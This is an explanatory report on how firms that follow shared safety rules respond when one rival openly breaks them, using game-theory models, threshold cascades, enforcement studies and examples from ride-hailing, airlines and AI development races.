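# How compliant firms respond when one firm breaks safety rules

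## What does it mean for one firm to defect, and how can the others respond?

Firms in the same industry often work under common safety rules. Some are laws, such as California's requirement of a permit to test self-driving cars. Others are promises to the public or to other firms, such as AI companies' published policies on testing their most capable models. Following a rule takes time and money, so each firm has a stake in whether its rivals follow it too. Economists and game theorists have studied what happens to other firms' compliance when one visibly stops following the rules.

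How a regulator responds to one firm's breach can affect whether other firms keep complying. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit and refused an order to stop, while 20 other companies held permits, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). If nothing had happened to Uber, those 20 might have concluded that the permit was optional. Edelman (2015), in *Whither Uber*, had feared that forgiving one ride service's violations might lead a series of others to drop their requirements as well. But within days California moved to revoke the registrations of 16 of the cars, and Uber took them off the road, as Thanawala (2016) reported in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*. This gave rivals who read the news another reason to keep their permits.

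In this report, a *defector* is a firm that openly breaks, refuses or withdraws from a safety rule that most comparable firms follow. The *compliant majority* are the firms still following the rule when the defection becomes known. *Erosion* is a fall in their compliance that the defection causes, and *backlash* is a hostile reaction from the public, customers, staff, rivals or officials to the defection.

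Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use "defect" more broadly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, where an AI company defects whenever it fails to keep its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. They concede that this yes-or-no definition is a simplification, since investment comes in degrees, a company can fall below the acceptable level without meaning to, and a vague agreement may not set a clear level. The narrower definition used here covers only visible breaches, because rivals cannot react to a breach they don't know about.

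### Four kinds of defection

The plainest kind of defection is open defiance of a binding rule, where a firm knows the rule applies and breaks it anyway. This is legally dangerous for the people in charge. The business judgment rule, under which courts normally decline to second-guess directors' decisions, does not protect directors who knowingly break the law, as Pollman (2018) points out in *Corporate Disobedience*.

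That gives a firm good reason to argue that a rule doesn't cover its product rather than defy the rule. Uber argued that its cars were not "autonomous" under California law because they still needed a human's active attention. It made this argument while ignoring an order to stop, so a firm can do both at once. Rivals learn about penalties when a firm defies a rule, but if a definitional argument succeeds, any firm with a similar product can reuse it immediately at little legal risk.

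Rivals can't respond to a concealed breach until they learn of it. Suppose a carmaker falsifies its brake tests for three years before a journalist exposes it. The carmaker becomes a defector, in the sense used here, on the day of the exposure. Its rivals then learn that cheating worked for three years but was eventually discovered, and it isn't obvious which lesson will influence them more.

Finally, a firm can refuse to make a voluntary promise that its peers have made, or make it and later withdraw it. Usually this breaks no law, so rivals have no fine to watch for. They do learn that one competitor may now spend less on safety than they do or release products sooner, and they can see whether anyone objects.

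### What the other firms can do

A compliant firm has roughly six options, and it can combine several of them:

- copy the defector, wholly or in part;
- hold to the rule and otherwise do nothing;
- advertise the difference between itself and the defector;
- report the defector to the authorities, or punish it directly, for instance by refusing to do business with it;
- ask for a binding law, to replace a promise or close a loophole;
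- move the activity to a place or legal category where the rule does not apply, which is known as regulatory arbitrage.

Uber once faced this choice as the compliant firm and published its reasoning. In an April 2013 policy paper, Uber (2013) complained that regulators in most cities had "chosen not to enforce" against unlicensed ride providers, and that staying out of this business had put it at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* (2013) identified the rivals as Lyft and Sidecar. Uber wrote that it could have done nothing, or could have used regulation to thwart its competitors, but that it "chose to compete". It would offer the same kind of service wherever regulators had given tacit approval. It also promised safety and insurance measures beyond what local bodies required of commercial transport, so a firm can copy a rival's breach without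 adopting all of the rival's practices.

The other options also have drawbacks. Advertising a better safety record works only if buyers can check it, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of complex AI systems can. A firm that reports or punishes a defector bears the burden of doing so, while every other compliant firm shares the benefit. AI companies can easily move to another country, so Askell and colleagues worry that national rules could lead countries to compete for firms without making anyone more careful.

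A firm can be sincere when it asks for regulation. Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition that would require companies, including itself, to invest in reducing the technology's risks. Askell and colleagues explain that a firm may want such rules because safeguards may not pay for themselves if nobody is liable for the harm. But rivals and outsiders may suspect the motive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one such dispute. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing frontier development, and critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

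### The games behind the responses

The option a firm prefers depends on what its own safety spending achieves and how that changes when a rival stops spending. Game theory has standard names for the main cases, and one example covers most of them.

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) imagine two airlines deciding whether to screen checked bags for bombs. An airline that does not screen runs a 10% risk of an explosion from a bag it checked in itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% risk from a bag transferred between flights, which an airline cannot reduce by screening its own passengers. An explosion costs 1,000, and a second one adds nothing to the loss. The risks are unrealistically high, which keeps the arithmetic simple. They set the price of screening at 95, and the table uses the same formulas to add a lower and a higher price.

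| Expected cost to one airline | Screening costs 75 | Screening costs 95 | Screening costs 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both airlines screen | 75 | 95 | 110 |
| It screens, the other does not | 275 | 295 | 310 |
| It does not screen, the other does | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither screens | 280 | 280 | 280 |

When the price of screening is 95 and the other airline screens, an airline's costs are 95 if it screens and 100 if it doesn't, so screening is cheaper. If the other airline doesn't screen, those costs are 295 and 280, so not screening is cheaper. Both screening and neither screening are therefore stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither airline gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this kind of game an *assurance game* or a *stag hunt*, after a fable in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A single defection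 can undo compliance here even if neither airline is greedy or badly run, because the compliant airline may stop screening even though it would still want to screen if it could count on the other to do the same.

According to Askell and colleagues, a firm should comply if complying has the higher expected value, given how likely the other firm is to comply. In the airline case, screening saves 5 if the other airline screens and wastes 15 if it does not, so an airline should screen only if it is more than 75% confident that the other will. News that lowered its confidence from 80% to 70% would be enough to make it stop.

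At a price of 110 the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Not screening now costs an airline less whatever the other does (100 against 110 if the other screens, 280 against 310 if it doesn't), yet both would be far better off if both screened than if neither did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

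In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a self-interested firm would break the rules whatever its rivals did. If firms in this position are complying, they must have a reason that the payoffs leave out, such as a fine, a conscience, or the prospect of dealing with the same rivals for years. A rival's defection then matters mainly for what it reveals about that reason. Firms that comply for fear of a fine, for example, learn that they can stop if the defector is not fined, and that they cannot if it is fined heavily. Most of the ambiguity about whether a defection acts as permission or as a warning comes from these different lessons.

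When screening costs 75, it is worth paying for whatever the other airline does, so a compliant airline will keep screening if the other defects. But the defection raises its expected cost from 75 to 275, so it would pay up to 200 to get the other airline to screen again.

AI companies could be in any of these positions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which two companies choose how strictly to guard against misuse. The company narrating the scenario does worst if it alone is strict, better if both are lax, and better still if both are strict. This ranking fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. It is a prisoner's dilemma if the company would do even better by being lax while its rival stays strict, and an assurance game if it would do worse.

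The answer can also change over time. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop a technology, where moving too far ahead of safety research risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing, where the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both are equilibria. This is much the same three-way split as in the airline table, but with the danger varying instead of the price, and it suggests that one rival's haste matters most in the middle range.

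When there are many firms, safety spending is often a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose ten firms can each put 10 into shared safety research, and every 10 spent produces benefits worth 30, split evenly among the ten firms. If everyone pays, each firm receives 30 for its 10. If one stops paying, every firm receives 27 instead of 30, but the one that stopped also keeps its 10.

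So the defection costs each of the others 3, but it doesn't change their incentives. A company that stops paying saves 10 and loses the 3 it got back from its own contribution, so it gains 7, just as it would have before the defection. If the others now stop paying too, this simple kind of self-interest can't explain why.

One explanation is that many people are *conditional cooperators*, who follow a rule as long as enough others do. Such a manager might contribute 10 if everyone else is expected to, 5 if only half are, and nothing if nobody is. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications of a laboratory test for this trait, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, though many people were free riders.

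*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern among pairs of people playing a simplified AI race. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. This result came from an exploratory analysis, done after the study's preregistered hypotheses had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The players were also individuals competing for modest stakes, whereas a firm has a board, lawyers and a budget. Even among conditional cooperators, the response depends largely on how many defectors it takes to make each one stop complying (its threshold), and on whether it follows a trigger strategy of complying only until anyone defects.

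### How to tell whether the defection caused the change

If one firm defects and several others relax their standards over the following year, that pattern alone does not show that the defection spread. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. However long they watched, an observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to something else.

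According to *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), evidence of influence can come from randomized experiments, from people's own accounts of their reasons, or from records of what they did. Nobody can randomly assign defectors to real industries. Firms' own accounts are useful but self-serving. In 2013, for example, Uber had an incentive to present its move as a response to its rivals and to regulators' inaction. That leaves records, which need to meet three conditions.

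To show that a defection eroded other firms' compliance, researchers need compliance measured the same way before and after it. This is hard because a scandal tends to bring more inspections, which find more breaches even if nothing else has changed. Researchers also need a comparison group of similar firms that the defection did not touch, which may be impossible to find if the defection is famous. If compliance fell from 90% to 70% among the defector's rivals, but from 90% to 75% among similar firms elsewhere, then at most 5 of the 20 points look like erosion caused by the defection. Finally, the other firms must have made their decisions after they heard the news.

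The same conditions apply to a claim that a defection made the other firms *more* careful, since officials may have been planning stricter inspections anyway. When the other firms become less careful, three things are especially easy to mistake for contagion.

One is a shared cost shock. If the price of screening rises from 95 to 110, both airlines in the example have reason to stop. One of them will probably stop first, and it will look like a leader even if the other never noticed that it had stopped.

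A breach that looks like a response to a rival's may also have been planned before it. A company that drops a safety test in March, a month after its rival did, may have decided to do so in December. Budgets and board minutes would show this, but outsiders rarely see them.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out may be that the rule was failing anyway. Lyft, Sidecar and Uber's UberX service all entered the San Francisco market in 2012, when their legality was in serious doubt. Flores and Rayle recount in *How cities use regulation for innovation* that, after long debate, the regulators decided to welcome them and wrote a new framework that made them legal. A company that joined in during that debate might have been copying its rivals or might have guessed which way the regulators were leaning, and its entry date alone wouldn't show which.

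## When would one defection lead the others to stop complying?

One firm's defection gives the others a reason to stop complying when it causes them a loss they could avoid by defecting too. In the shared research example, the others lost the same amount whether or not they went on paying, so one firm's refusal gave them no reason to stop. But if a firm lowers its prices by breaking safety rules and draws customers away from compliant firms, those firms have a reason to break the rules too, because they can win the customers back the same way.

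### Ten firms in a chain

Suppose ten firms share a safety rule. Complying costs each firm 4. Each defector takes a further 1 from every firm that still complies, perhaps by undercutting its prices, and takes nothing from other defectors. A firm also gains *r* from its own compliance, through fewer accidents, for example, or the trust of cautious customers, and *r* differs from firm to firm. A firm with *k* defectors among its rivals defects when 4 + *k* is greater than *r*.

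Firm 1 has an *r* of only 2.5, so it defects even if everyone else complies. Firm 2 has an *r* of 4.5, firm 3 has 5.5, and so on up to 12.5 for firm 10.

| Firm | Gain from complying (*r*) | Rivals already defecting (*k*) | Cost of complying (4 + *k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3 | 7 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 12.5 | 9 | 13 |

Firm 2 complied at a cost of 4 because it gained 4.5. Once firm 1 defects, firm 2's cost of complying rises to 5, so it stops. That raises firm 3's cost to 6, and it stops too. Each defection raises the cost for the remaining firms, until firm 10 faces a cost of 13 for a gain of 12.5 and also stops. Firm 1 saves 1.5 by defecting, while the other nine firms lose the combined net benefit of 40.5 they had from complying.

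If firm 2's gain from complying were 5.5 instead of 4.5, and nothing else changed, no firm would follow firm 1 in defecting. After firm 1 defected, complying would cost each of the others 5, and each would gain at least 5.5 from it. The average gain across the industry would rise only from 7.9 to 8.0, but the number of defectors would fall from ten to one.

The outcomes differ because of the firms' thresholds, the number of other firms that must defect before each one does. In the original industry, the thresholds run from 0 to 9 in steps of one, so each defection triggers the next. In the altered industry, no firm has a threshold of 1, so no other firm follows the first defector.

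Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) makes the same point with a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 riot. If the person who would join after seeing one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, only one person riots. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

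Granovetter argued that a group's behavior is a poor guide to what its members are like. A regulator who sees nine firms keep complying after a defection can't conclude that they are committed to the rule, since they may be almost as close to giving up as the firms in an industry that collapsed. Knowing the firms' average commitment wouldn't help much either. In his model of a riot, Granovetter held the average threshold at 25 and widened the bell curve of thresholds around it. The number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

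### How easily the chain breaks or restarts

In the altered industry, one defector does not lead the others to stop complying, but two can. Suppose firm 7 skips its safety tests by mistake for a month while firm 1 is defecting. Firms 2 and 3 now see two defectors, so complying costs them 6 for a gain of 5.5, and they stop. Even if firm 7 corrects its mistake the next month, firms 1, 2 and 3 are defecting by then. Firm 4 therefore faces a cost of 7 for a gain of 6.5, so it stops too, and the remaining firms follow in turn.

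In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added occasional mistakes of this kind to Granovetter's model. When everyone in groups of 100 with thresholds at the critical spread followed their threshold exactly, nearly everybody joined in in about a quarter of the groups, and the rest stalled. With an average error rate of about 3%, every group eventually joined in, because mistakes kept the chain going where it would otherwise have stopped. Outcomes in groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable with mistakes (a standard error of 21 percentage points) as without them (27 points). Many industries with safety rules have about ten firms or fewer, so even a good survey of their attitudes might not predict what one defection would do.

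A firm may also lose more from some rivals' defections than from others'. Suppose firm 2 in the altered industry sells to the same customers as firm 1 and loses twice as much from firm 1's defection. Firm 2's cost of complying then rises from 5 to 6, which is more than its gain of 5.5, and all ten firms end up defecting again.

In Granovetter's simulations, though, unequal influence was better at stopping complete cascades than at starting them. In the crowd where all 100 people would otherwise have rioted, giving friends more influence than strangers usually left a single rioter. In the crowd with a gap, it rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. A total collapse needs an unbroken run of thresholds, which almost any irregularity can break, but compliance can partially erode if just one or two firms were barely complying.

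The chain also runs backwards. If someone persuades firm 1 to comply again after all ten have defected, firm 10's cost falls to 12, below its gain of 12.5, so it returns. Firm 9 then returns, then firm 8, and so on until the whole industry complies. This may be too optimistic for real firms. A company that has dismissed its safety staff has to hire and train new ones, so it might return only when there are fewer defectors than when it left.

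Two other simplifications matter more. The firms react only to defections they can already see and don't anticipate further ones. They also face no penalties, whereas a fine for defecting would raise every firm's threshold.

### When a rival's lapse makes safety worth less

The loss of 1 per defector in the ten-firm model is an assumption. Kunreuther and Heal show how a similar effect can come from the risk itself, without competition for customers.

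An airline faces a risk *p* (0.1 in the earlier example) from its own bags, a risk *q* (0.2) from the other airline's unscreened bags, and a loss *L* (1,000) if a bomb destroys its plane. Screening its own bags saves the airline *pL*, or 100, on average if the other airline also screens, but only *pL*(1 − *q*), or 80, if the other does not. The saving is smaller because a plane can be lost only once, and a bomb in a transferred bag would sometimes destroy it anyway.

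If screening costs 90, one airline's lapse removes the other's reason to screen. Economists call safety efforts like these *strategic complements*, meaning that each firm's incentive to make an effort rises and falls with the others' efforts.

Kunreuther and Heal also give formulas for more than two airlines, in which a dangerous bag is equally likely to go to any of the other airlines. With ten airlines and the same risks as in the two-airline case, each lapsed airline passes a bomb to any particular rival only about 2.2% of the time. Screening is then worth 97.8 to an airline after one other airline lapses, 91.4 after four lapse and 89.4 after five. If screening costs 90, the other airlines would keep screening through four lapses and stop at the fifth, whereas a single lapse is enough to make the other airline stop when there are only two.

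This dilution happens because a bomb destroys only one plane. A computer virus can damage every machine on a network, so adding machines doesn't reduce the risk that an infected one poses to each of the others. Suppose each of ten unprotected computers has a 20% chance of catching a virus from outside and a 10% chance of infecting all the others, with a loss of 1,000 as before. Protecting one computer is worth 200 if the other nine are protected, 180 if one of them is unprotected, and about 77 if all nine are unprotected. If protection costs 190, one unprotected computer is enough to make everyone else stop paying for protection. In very large networks, the value of protecting one machine falls almost to zero when the others are unprotected.

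One firm's defection is more likely to lead the others to stop complying if an accident at one firm would hurt every firm, for instance by setting off a panic or a ban, than if it would hurt only that firm and perhaps one other. But this is true only if the shared harm would make a careful firm's own precautions less useful. A firm that would still gain the full benefit of avoiding its own accident has no reason to relax its precautions, however much a rival's accident would hurt it.

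Some firms also pass on more risk than others. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give an example with three airlines, in which airline C transfers far more risk than A or B. Screening costs A and B 85 each, and is worth at most 75 to either of them if C does not screen, but at least 90 if C does. Heal and Kunreuther use the example to show that persuading C to screen would lead A and B to screen too. The same figures imply that if all three are screening and C stops, A and B will also stop, whereas if A stops instead, B will keep screening. The number of defectors can therefore be misleading, because a single defector that passes on a lot of risk may reduce compliance more than several that pass on little.

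### The threat to stop complying

Firms that expect to deal with each other for years can discourage defection with a trigger strategy, in which each firm complies until another defects and then stops complying. The threat deters a firm that cares enough about the future.

Suppose two firms each earn 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both defect, while a firm that defects alone earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The online chapter *Repeated Games* uses these payoffs. If one firm follows a permanent trigger strategy, meaning it defects forever once the other defects, the other firm can earn 3 every year by complying, or 5 this year and 1 every year after by defecting. Defecting therefore gains it 2 this year and loses it 2 in every later year.

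Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the firm's patience, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year. With a patience of 0.5, a loss of 2 next year is equivalent to a loss of 1 today, the same loss a year later is equivalent to 0.5, and so on. These losses add up to 2, so the firm breaks even. A more patient firm does better to comply. In general, complying is at least as good as defecting when patience is at least (*d* − *m*)/(*d* − *p*), where *d* is the payoff from defecting alone, *m* is the payoff when both comply, and *p* is now the payoff when both defect rather than a probability. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

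A temporary punishment requires more patience than a permanent one to deter defection. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes from Northwestern University, analyzes a game with slightly different payoffs but the same balance of gain and loss. A permanent punishment again requires patience of at least 0.5, while one that lasts three rounds requires about 0.544 and one that lasts two requires about 0.618. A shorter punishment does less damage if someone defects by mistake, and the extra patience it requires is fairly small.

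All of this assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If both firms know which round is the last, nothing deters either from defecting in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A company that expects one firm to win the whole market within a few years might think it is in this situation. Even two very patient firms will both defect every year if each expects the other to.

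The shared research example shows why a threat that deters firms from stopping can still be a bad one to carry out. When all ten firms pay, each nets 20 a round, while a firm that stops alone gets 27. If the others respond by stopping for good, the firm that stopped first receives nothing from then on. This threat deters any firm whose patience is at least 7/27, or about 0.26, so it works even on fairly impatient firms.

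Suppose firm 1 stops paying anyway, perhaps because it is nearly bankrupt or its owner thinks the research is worthless, and nothing the others do will change that. If the other nine keep paying, each receives 27 for its 10 and nets 17. If they carry out their threat to stop paying too, each nets nothing, so each gives up 17 every round to punish a firm that will not respond. Yet each of them would still stop if it expected the others to, since a firm that pays in alone gets back only 3 of its 10.

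The nine could prevent a collapse by agreeing that each will pay as long as the other eight do. The new threat deters firms with patience of at least 7/24 (about 0.29), so it is nearly as strong as the old one. The required patience rises as the group gives up on more firms, reaching about 0.78 when only four are left. Three firms would lose money even if all of them paid.

Firms may anticipate the new terms. If they expect the group to continue without the first defector, defecting first is worth 27 a round instead of 20, and the original threat no longer deters anyone. The compliant firms would like to forgive only a defector they cannot influence, but every defector has an incentive to seem beyond their influence.

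Firms can avoid part of this dilemma if they can withdraw cooperation from the defector alone. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) simulated players on a grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five. The most cautious players contributed to a group's fund only if all four other members were also willing to contribute. These players drove the defectors out, even when each unit contributed produced barely more than one unit of benefit. Players who always contributed died out against defectors unless each unit produced at least about 3.75 units of benefit.

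The cautious players succeeded because they stopped paying only in the groups they shared with a defector. This kept the defection from spreading, and players further away went on paying each other. It worked because each player dealt with only a few neighbors. If the whole industry belongs to one agreement, a single defector is in everyone's group, and firms this cautious would all stop complying at once. An industry with several smaller joint projects might do better, because firms could leave the projects that include the defector and stay in the rest.

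### Breaches that firms can't see clearly

So far every firm has known who defected. But firms often see only a result, such as a run of accidents, which could come from a rival's carelessness or from bad luck. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem in a cartel whose members hold back production to keep the price high. The members can see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether the price fell because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. They agree that whenever the price falls below a set level, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

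In the equilibrium that Green and Porter describe, nobody ever cheats, so only weak demand sets off a punishment. The firms know this but punish anyway, because if they let a low price pass, cheating would become profitable and the cartel would fall apart. In their example, which uses figures close to estimates for American railroads in the 1880s, a punishment begins about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

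Suppose an industry of careful firms still has a bad quarter for safety 5% of the time, and one firm's secret cheating would raise this to 15%. If each bad quarter triggers a spell of punishment that costs every firm 30, cheating adds 3 to a firm's expected losses, which deters any firm that would gain less than 3 from it. But even when no firm cheats, each loses an average of 1.5 a quarter to punishment.

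An industry-wide fall in compliance therefore doesn't always mean that cooperation has broken down. If the firms later return to the old standard together, the fall may have helped deter them from breaking the rules.

Few safety rules are likely to work like this, for two reasons. First, Green and Porter assume that firms cannot single out a suspected cheat for punishment, whereas rivals of a firm that openly breaks a safety rule know which firm to blame. Second, customers pay lower prices when a cartel suspends its agreement, but suspending safety precautions would put customers and bystanders in more danger, and regulators would probably intervene before the punishment was over.

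### Races between AI developers

Models of AI races also take into account who is ahead, which a simple count of defectors leaves out. The basic argument is that being first can be valuable enough to make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even though it makes harm more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han trace this argument to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and a 2020 model by Han and co-authors.

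Fernández Domingos and Han note that race models have often left out developers who react to what a rival has just done. This is a serious gap when studying whether defection spreads. A model in which each developer is careful or careless regardless of what rivals do can show why many would be careless, but it can't show one developer's carelessness causing another's.

Their own model includes such reactions. Two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. Safe work moves a developer forward 1 step, while unsafe work moves it forward 1.5 steps and pays more immediately. Unsafe work also adds to the chance that the developer will suffer a setback if it wins or ties. This chance is capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

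The developers follow one of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then respond to the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then respond to it. Strategies that earn more become more common over time, as if developers imitated successful rivals. When earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, the most successful strategy depends on the maximum risk. Being always unsafe is best at 10%, starting unsafe and then responding is best at 60%, and starting safe and then responding is best only at 90%. The version that best fits the choices of people who played the game is much more random, and its outcomes are more mixed.

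A simple example suggests why starting safe is so hard to sustain. Suppose a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move, and the rival is always unsafe. In the first round, the developer moves 1 step and the rival moves 1.5. After that, both move 1.5 steps a round, so the developer stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. That gap may lose it the prize, whereas a firm that retaliates quickly in an ordinary repeated game loses only one round's profit.

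These results depend on strong assumptions. There are only two developers, so a single defection involves half the industry and leaves no compliant majority. No regulator, customer or employee reacts to unsafe work. The added risk falls only on the developer that took it, so, unlike in the airline case, one developer's carelessness never makes the other's precautions less useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, by contrast, a disaster hits both firms.

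A prisoner's dilemma may not be the right starting point. *GT-HarmBench* used a language model to match AI risks to six standard games. The 604 risks that involved several actors making strategic choices fitted an average of three games each. The model was asked for every plausible match, so this average somewhat overstates the ambiguity. Still, two managers could disagree about whether to respond to the same defection by copying the rival or reassuring it.

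If position matters as much as the race models suggest, the effect of a defection should depend on the defector's place in the race. A company far behind may drop its safety tests and gain some ground without overtaking anyone, which gives the leader little reason to copy it. If the leader drops its tests, every company behind it loses ground, and people who played the race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

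## When would one defection make the others comply more?

One firm's defection can make the others comply more if it raises the penalty they expect for breaking the rule, or if it makes their own precautions more valuable to them. The ten firms in the chain faced no penalty. If we add one, a firm defects when 4 + *k* is greater than *r* plus its *expected penalty*, which is the firm's estimate of the chance of punishment multiplied by its estimate of the size of the punishment.

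If every firm believes the expected penalty is 1, complying is worth 3.5 to firm 1 and costs it 4, so it still defects. Firm 2's cost then rises to 5, but complying is worth 5.5 to it, so it keeps complying. No other firm defects either.

If the regulator does nothing about firm 1, and the others conclude that the penalty is really 0, the original chain repeats and all ten firms defect. Whether firm 1's breach results in one defector or ten therefore depends on what the other firms believe about the regulator.

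In this industry the others keep complying as long as the expected penalty is at least 0.5, and below that all ten firms defect, so the belief doesn't have to fall to 0 for compliance to collapse. If the belief fell from 1 to 0.6, no firm would change its behavior, and the regulator might conclude that its inaction had been harmless. If the belief then fell to 0.4, all ten would defect.

### Learning from the regulator's response

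When one firm openly breaks the rules, the others can learn how strict the regulator is from its response. Suppose the fine is 2, and the firms think the regulator is equally likely to be strict, fining 90% of open breaches, or lax, fining 10%. They therefore put the chance of a fine at 50% and the expected penalty at 1. If the regulator fines firm 1, the others should become 90% sure that it is strict. The expected penalty then rises to 1.64, which is enough to make even firm 1 comply again. If the regulator ignores the breach, the expected penalty falls to 0.36 and all ten firms defect.

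Before the regulator responds, the firms consider a fine and inaction equally likely, and the average of 1.64 and 0.36 is 1, so the breach alone gives them no reason to expect more or less enforcement. But inaction leads nine firms to stop complying, while a fine brings only one back into compliance.

A regulator with a long record risks less by ignoring a breach. If the firms had been 99% sure that the regulator was strict, one ignored breach would have lowered the expected penalty only from about 1.78 to 1.67, and no other firm would have broken the rule. The risk is greatest when a new agency, or an old one with a new rule, ignores the first firm that openly breaks the rule.

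### What happens to the neighbors of a punished rule-breaker

American paper mills seem to learn from each other's fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied monthly pollution reports from 217 large pulp and paper mills. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations, and regulators issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across all mills in the same state. Including any extra effect on the fined mill raised this only to 67%, so the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

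Violations might have fallen even without the fines, because regulators issue fines after bad spells, which tend to end anyway. The timing makes this explanation somewhat less likely, since unusual runs of violations faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. The effect was small in absolute terms, because only about 2% of mills were in violation in a typical month. The estimated reduction in the second year after a fine was 27%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

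Shimshack and Ward also expected mills to lower their estimate of the penalty when regulators left violations unpunished. But their analysis doesn't measure ignored violations separately, so it is stronger evidence that a fine increases compliance than that inaction reduces it.

A study of Austrian television licenses comes closer to an experiment. Households with a television or radio must register and pay an annual fee, and inspectors visit those that haven't registered. The inspectors choose their own routes, earn €20 for each household they sign up, and pay for their own travel. In the snowy winter of 2005–06, they avoided the mountains and worked more in lower-lying places. Snow should have little influence on whether a household registers voluntarily, so Rincke and Traxler (2009), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, used it to separate the effect of inspections from inspectors' tendency to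 go where evasion is common.

Across 1,275 municipalities over five months, every three households that inspectors caught led about one more to register unprompted. A typical town of 1,000 households had about 60 evaders. If inspectors caught 20 of them, about 7 of the remaining 40 would probably register.

The news probably spread by word of mouth. The inspectors wore no uniforms and did not announce their visits, and the effect was about as large when Rincke and Traxler left out places where someone had registered in the same building as a detected household or very close by. Hertie School's *Contagious compliance* describes a follow-up study of more than 500,000 households, based on a randomized trial, in which letters to suspected evaders also raised compliance among neighbors who had not received one.

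These results are good evidence that punishing a rule-breaker makes others more careful than letting the rule-breaker off does. They don't show that a breach followed by punishment leaves an industry more careful than if nobody had broken the rule. They also concern ordinary offenders, many of them known only locally. Many more people would hear about a famous firm's breach, whether or not it was fined.

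### Why a lone defector is cheap to punish

Punishing one firm takes far fewer resources than punishing ten. The crime policy scholar Mark Kleiman uses a classroom to show why this matters in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). If one child in a quiet class throws a spitball, the teacher can give that child her full attention, and the others learn that they wouldn't get away with it. If several children are misbehaving and two are fighting, she has no time to deal with spitballs. The same children with the same teacher can therefore end up either orderly or disorderly.

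Kleiman also gives a numerical example in which two people must each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. A lone violator is sure to pay $15, so complying is cheaper. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, so violating is cheaper. The enforcer can get both to comply without extra resources by announcing which of the two it would punish first. That person complies, which leaves the other facing certain punishment, so the other complies too and the enforcer never has to punish anyone.

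The ten-firm industry has the same two patterns if its regulator can issue only one fine a year, of 2. A lone defector is certain to be fined, so even firm 1 complies. If firms 1 to 3 lapse together, each expects to pay about 0.67. Firm 3 is then slightly better off complying again, and once it does, firms 1 and 2 follow. But if firms 1 to 4 lapse together, firm 5 would expect to pay only 0.4 if it joined them, so it lapses too, and then so do the remaining firms.

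A priority list could still bring all ten firms back into compliance, but here the order matters. When everyone is defecting, complying costs a firm 13. Threatening firm 1 first would fail, because even with the fine, complying is worth only 4.5 to it. The same threat would work on firm 10, for which complying is worth 14.5. The regulator could then threaten firm 9, and so on down to firm 1. It would have to explain to the public why it started with the firm that valued the rule most and ended with the original offender.

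It is much easier to act before the others join in. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) argue similarly in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that when a policy change makes the illegal tobacco trade more profitable, enforcement achieves more before the market has grown than the same effort does afterward.

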